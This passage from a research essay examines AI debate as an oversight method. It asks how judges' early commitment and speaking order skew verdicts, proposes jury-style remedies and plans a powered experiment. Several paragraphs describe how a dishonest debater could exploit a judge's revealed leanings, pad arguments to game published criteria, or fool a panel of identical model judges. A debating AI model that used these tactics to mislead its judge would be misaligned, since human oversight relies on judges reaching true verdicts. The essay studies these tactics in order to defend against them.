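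None of these comparisons measured early commitment, but the data Michael and colleagues collected could be used to measure it. Their judges stated a probability after every round. In debates between people, judges tended to be right more often than they claimed when they stated probabilities below 90%, and less often when they stated higher ones. Judges with moderate leanings mid-debate were therefore too cautious, if anything, and those who had become nearly certain were overconfident. Researchers could also use the data to check whether judges who leaned one way after the first round tended to move further that way, as He and colleagues did with models' written reasoning.

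Judges also reveal what they think to the debaters when they ask questions. In Michael's debates, the debaters could see the judge's probability, and the judge's messages often showed which side the judge favored. When Khan and colleagues used those transcripts to train a model judge, they deleted the human judge's last message because it often contained something like "I'm leaning towards A". An honest debater can use this information to clear up a misunderstanding, but a dishonest one can use it to choose which false belief to reinforce and to drop arguments that are failing.

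Arizona's screening of jurors' unsigned questions suggests a safer way to let judges of AI debate ask questions. A third party could remove any sign of which debater the judge favors, then put the same question to both debaters, who would answer without seeing each other's reply. If the judge is a model, one copy could write the questions and another copy, which is never shown the reasons for them, could decide the debate. This approach is untested with either human or model judges.

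### Preliminary instructions: criteria before the first speech

A human judge could read one page before the debate starts. It would give the exact wording of the question, what counts as evidence, what to do if the two cases seem equally good, and the rule that both sides must support their claims to the same standard. A model judge would get the same text in its instructions.

In court, jurors who know what each side must prove might wait to decide until they have heard evidence on every point. Mock jurors waited longer in Smith's study, but not in the one by Bourgeois and colleagues. It is a guess that this would also work for judges of AI debate, and the benefit may be smaller because many debates concern a single question of fact, with no list of legal elements. The page should help most where the question is ambiguous. Michael and colleagues warn that a debater might persuade a judge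 to read the question in a way that leads to the wrong answer, and a judge who settles the question's meaning beforehand is harder to persuade in this way.

The burden of proof needs more care. A criminal court deliberately starts jurors on the defendant's side. But when two answers to a question are equally likely to be right, placing the burden on one side gives the other an unjustified advantage, and a judge who distorts new evidence to favor the leading side will increase it. Michael and colleagues let judges place burdens on debaters during the debate, which is even riskier because a judge may well demand more proof from the side they already doubt.

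*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) gives model judges detailed instructions to hold both sides to the same standard, note unanswered arguments and avoid crediting the same point twice. The experiment did not test the effect of these instructions. Showing judges worked examples has had mixed results. Khan and colleagues raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six points with a few sample debates, but Kenton and colleagues found no significant gain with other models.

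Debaters can tailor their arguments to published criteria. If unanswered arguments count, a debater can gain an advantage by making more of them than its opponent has room to answer. If the judge must check five headings, the side that speaks first can put a plausible sentence under each and make its case look complete. Critics of instructing jurors on the law early in a trial feared that plaintiffs would do the same. A short list of criteria leaves debaters less room for this than a long one.

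A rule that makes judges wait may help more than advice. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the first, and again after they change sides, so that the losing debater can reply to the judge's new reasoning. Liu and colleagues went further and didn't let judges give a verdict until the last speech. Such a rule ensures that the judge sees the reply, but not that the judge weighs it fairly.

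### Discussion: conferring midway or voting separately

Three judges reading the same debate could confer after the second round, much as Arizona's civil jurors may confer during a trial, or judge separately and have their verdicts combined at the end.

Human judges of a short debate would gain little from conferring midway. Its best-documented benefit in Tucson was that jurors corrected one another's memory of the testimony, and judges with a transcript can check their own. The known risk may well still apply to them. Kerr and Jung's mock juries treated evidence they had discussed halfway through as "already covered" and gave more weight to what came later. Nobody has tested either effect on people judging AI debates, where judges have so far conferred only after the last speech. The benefit could outweigh the risk in a debate that runs for days and produces far too much material to reread.

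There is more evidence on models, though from a different task. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different companies judge whether pieces of code were correct. The models voted alone, then saw one another's verdicts and short extracts of the reasoning, and voted again. Shu tracked 291 pieces of code through every round.

| | Voting alone | After seeing the other verdicts once |
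|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts | 39.5% | 95.2% |
| Decided by a single vote (4 to 3) | 10 | 2 |

Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Of the verdicts that judges changed, 96% moved towards the majority they had been shown.

Shu's control groups show that much of the agreement came from the models reconsidering their verdicts, rather than persuading or giving in to one another. Asking each judge to look again, without telling it what the others had decided, produced 80% of the rise in unanimity. Showing the others' verdicts without any reasoning produced 91.5%, so the arguments themselves added very little.

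The lost disagreement had been a useful warning of error. Across all 600 pieces of code, the panel's first vote was right 65% of the time when it split 4 to 3 and 86% of the time otherwise. By the third round of exchanges, every wrong verdict in the tracked set was unanimous. The 291 pieces in that set were easier than average, because Shu had to drop any piece on which a judge failed to give a readable answer, and judges failed most often on contested ones.

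Shu's judges had all the material from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how conferring works when half the evidence is still to come. But it gives no reason to think conferring would help, and it gives a good reason to collect votes before judges confer. Separate votes have a better record, both in Carro and colleagues' experiments with people and in Khan and colleagues' experiments with models. Khan and colleagues gained four points by having GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate three times and taking the majority. Disagreements among separate judges could also show which debates need another round or a more careful judge.

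If a panel of judges confers, a debater needs to win over only its most influential member. If the judges are copies of one model, an argument that fools one will probably fool the rest, even if they don't confer. The "already covered" effect would also reward a debater who saved the best argument until after the break.

### Remedies courts can seldom use

The organiser of an AI debate can often come close to repeating it with the other side going first, which a court cannot do with a trial, but this requires a second reading.

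Swapping the order of speeches is simplest when they are simultaneous, because neither speech in a round answers the other. When the debaters take turns, putting the reply first makes little sense, so organisers would have to hold a new debate with the roles reversed. *When Order Matters* (2026) points out that this changes what the debaters write, because each speech responds to the ones before it. Any difference in the verdict may then come from better arguments rather than the judge's reading order.

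Khan and colleagues kept the same speeches and changed only their order on the page, whereas Kenton and colleagues generated new debates for the reversed order. Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders made the judges' preference for one position less variable but did not change its average, and they concluded that assigning positions at random is enough. That is reasonable if the verdicts are used as training data, where a bias that favours each side equally often will mostly average out, but random assignment does little for someone who needs the right answer to one question.

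Simultaneous speeches also keep either debater from getting an extra reply. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between simultaneous and alternating debates, but going second could still be an advantage. If judges were right 80% of the time when the debater with the correct answer spoke second and 60% when that debater spoke first, their accuracy over an equal number of each would be 70%, the same as if they were right 70% of the time in either order.

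With simultaneous speeches, the organiser can also change whose speech comes first from round to round. Carro and colleagues similarly reversed the order of their model judges' messages between the first and second rounds of deliberation. The results below are for three rounds of debate in the invented case where each side has three equally strong items and the judge distorts new evidence but forgets nothing.

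| Who comes first in each round | Final total (log-odds) | Judge's probability that side A is right |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | +0.90 | 71% |
| B, B, B | −0.90 | 29% |
| A, B, B | −0.07 | 48% |

Side A's advantage in the first round roughly equals side B's in the other two, because an early lead has more time to grow. The right pattern depends on how strongly the judge distorts evidence, which nobody has measured in a debate, and a judge who also forgets would need a different pattern. But reordering requires no extra resources, and a short experiment could test several patterns.

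A fresh judge who reads the debate in the other order is a stronger check, because the two verdicts can be compared. If they agree, order probably did not decide the verdict. If they differ, the debate can go to a third judge or another round. A fresh human judge has to be a new person, since nobody can forget the first reading, but a model only needs a new conversation. A model's confidence cannot replace this comparison. Khan and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4-Turbo changed its answer when the order changed, yet was over 98% sure both times.

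When a judge reads a debate in the other order, the sides should be swapped within each round, rather than the speeches reversed from last to first. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) shuffled the arguments in debates while keeping track of which one answered which, and Llama 3 70B generally became worse at ranking their strength. A judge who read the rebuttals before the claims might reach a different verdict just from confusion.

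Another possibility is to shorten the debate, so that judges have less time to commit early. Kenton's model judges did as well after one round as after three, and Khan's did best after one or two. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that an extra rebuttal speech nearly made up for using a weaker judge, and some of Michael's human judges went wrong because they stopped after one round. Short debates therefore suit capable model judges better than they suit people.

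In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) change the debaters' task so that the two models may abandon their first answers and try to find the exact point on which they disagree. On very hard exam questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. When the two models agree, the judge has no opposing cases to read, so their order can't matter. But the method assumes that both models are trying to find the truth, whereas debate is meant to work even when one of them isn't.

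These remedies make the jury procedures largely unnecessary in the common case where a model judge reads a short debate with simultaneous speeches. The judge can read the whole debate before writing anything, and a new copy can judge it again with the sides swapped. Since the swap already deals with the effects of order, notes or discussion would be worth adding only if they made verdicts more accurate.

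Swapping the order in which judges read the two sides doesn't help when they settle on a detail that is equally vivid in either position, such as the colonel's large pockets in Liu and colleagues' necklace story. Two judges who blamed him for his pockets would agree whichever side they read first. A record of claims might help by showing that the dents in the carpet still had no innocent explanation. Human judges of long debates also still need some procedure, because rereading everything in another order may cost more than anyone will pay. Judges of alternating debates need one too, because changing the order would require running the debate again.

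### A test that crosses speaking order with a procedure

The record of claims is a good first procedure to test because it requires few resources and addresses a mistake that judges are known to make. Each judge would read one debate with simultaneous speeches, and would be randomly assigned either to keep a record or to spend the same time rereading. The side arguing for the truth would also be randomly assigned to come first or second in every round. If the judges without a record didn't reread, any benefit of keeping one might come just from spending longer on the debate.

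Liu and colleagues' judges did 22 points better when the true side spoke first. If the gap starts at 20 points, the test should be able to detect whether a procedure cuts it to 10.

| Share of judges who are right | True side first | True side second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading only | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Record of claims | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

The quantity of interest is the difference between the two gaps, 10 points or 0.10. With *n* judgments in each of the four cells and choices near 50%, the arithmetic runs as follows:

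- Variance of the percentage in one cell: 0.5 × 0.5 / *n* = 0.25 / *n*
- Variance of the difference between the gaps, which draws on all four cells: 4 × 0.25 / *n* = 1 / *n*
- Standard error: 1 / √*n*
- Requirement for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level: 0.10 = (1.96 + 0.84) / √*n*
- Result: √*n* = 2.80 / 0.10 = 28, so *n* = 784

Four cells of 784 judgments each make 3,136 in total. Detecting a cut from 20 points to 15 would take four times as many. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed only 200 people for their experiment with human judges, but they planned for an effect about five times as large on the usual scale.

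The same 3,136 judgments would be enough to detect a change of about five points in overall accuracy. Measuring accuracy matters because a procedure could close the gap without improving it, as in the table above, where accuracy averages 50% in both rows. Such a procedure would make debates fairer to the debaters but no more useful for finding the right answer.

The test should use many debates, since Liu and colleagues had only four stories and could not separate the effect of order from that of difficulty. With 98 debates and eight judges per debate in each cell, the total is again 3,136. Every debate then appears in all four cells, so no cell has more of the hard cases than another. If the record helps much more in some debates than in others, the test will need more debates. In any case, the analysis should compare debates rather than treat all the judges as independent.

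Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes, plus 50 cents for the right answer, and excluded 31 of 400 participants. At those rates, the test would need about 3,400 people and cost roughly $16,000 before the recruitment platform's fees. It would cost more if keeping the record made the sessions longer.

A pilot should first check whether the 20-point gap exists, because Khan's human judges showed very little preference for either position. Detecting a gap that large takes only 98 judgments in each order, or 196 in all. If the pilot found no gap, the procedure would have nothing to reduce, and the full test would have to measure early commitment in some other way.

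The experiment should still measure early commitment, since a gap can have other causes. It could use Carlson and Russo's method. Halfway through the debate, some judges would say which side they prefer and then rate the next speech. These judges should be recruited in addition to the 3,136, because answering the question might change how they read the rest.

Model judges avoid that last problem. A researcher can copy the conversation halfway through and ask the copy which side is ahead, and the original then continues with no record of the question or the answer. But running the same model eight times on one debate yields much less information than asking eight people, because the model's answers will be nearly alike. A test on models should use 784 debates, each judged once in every cell.
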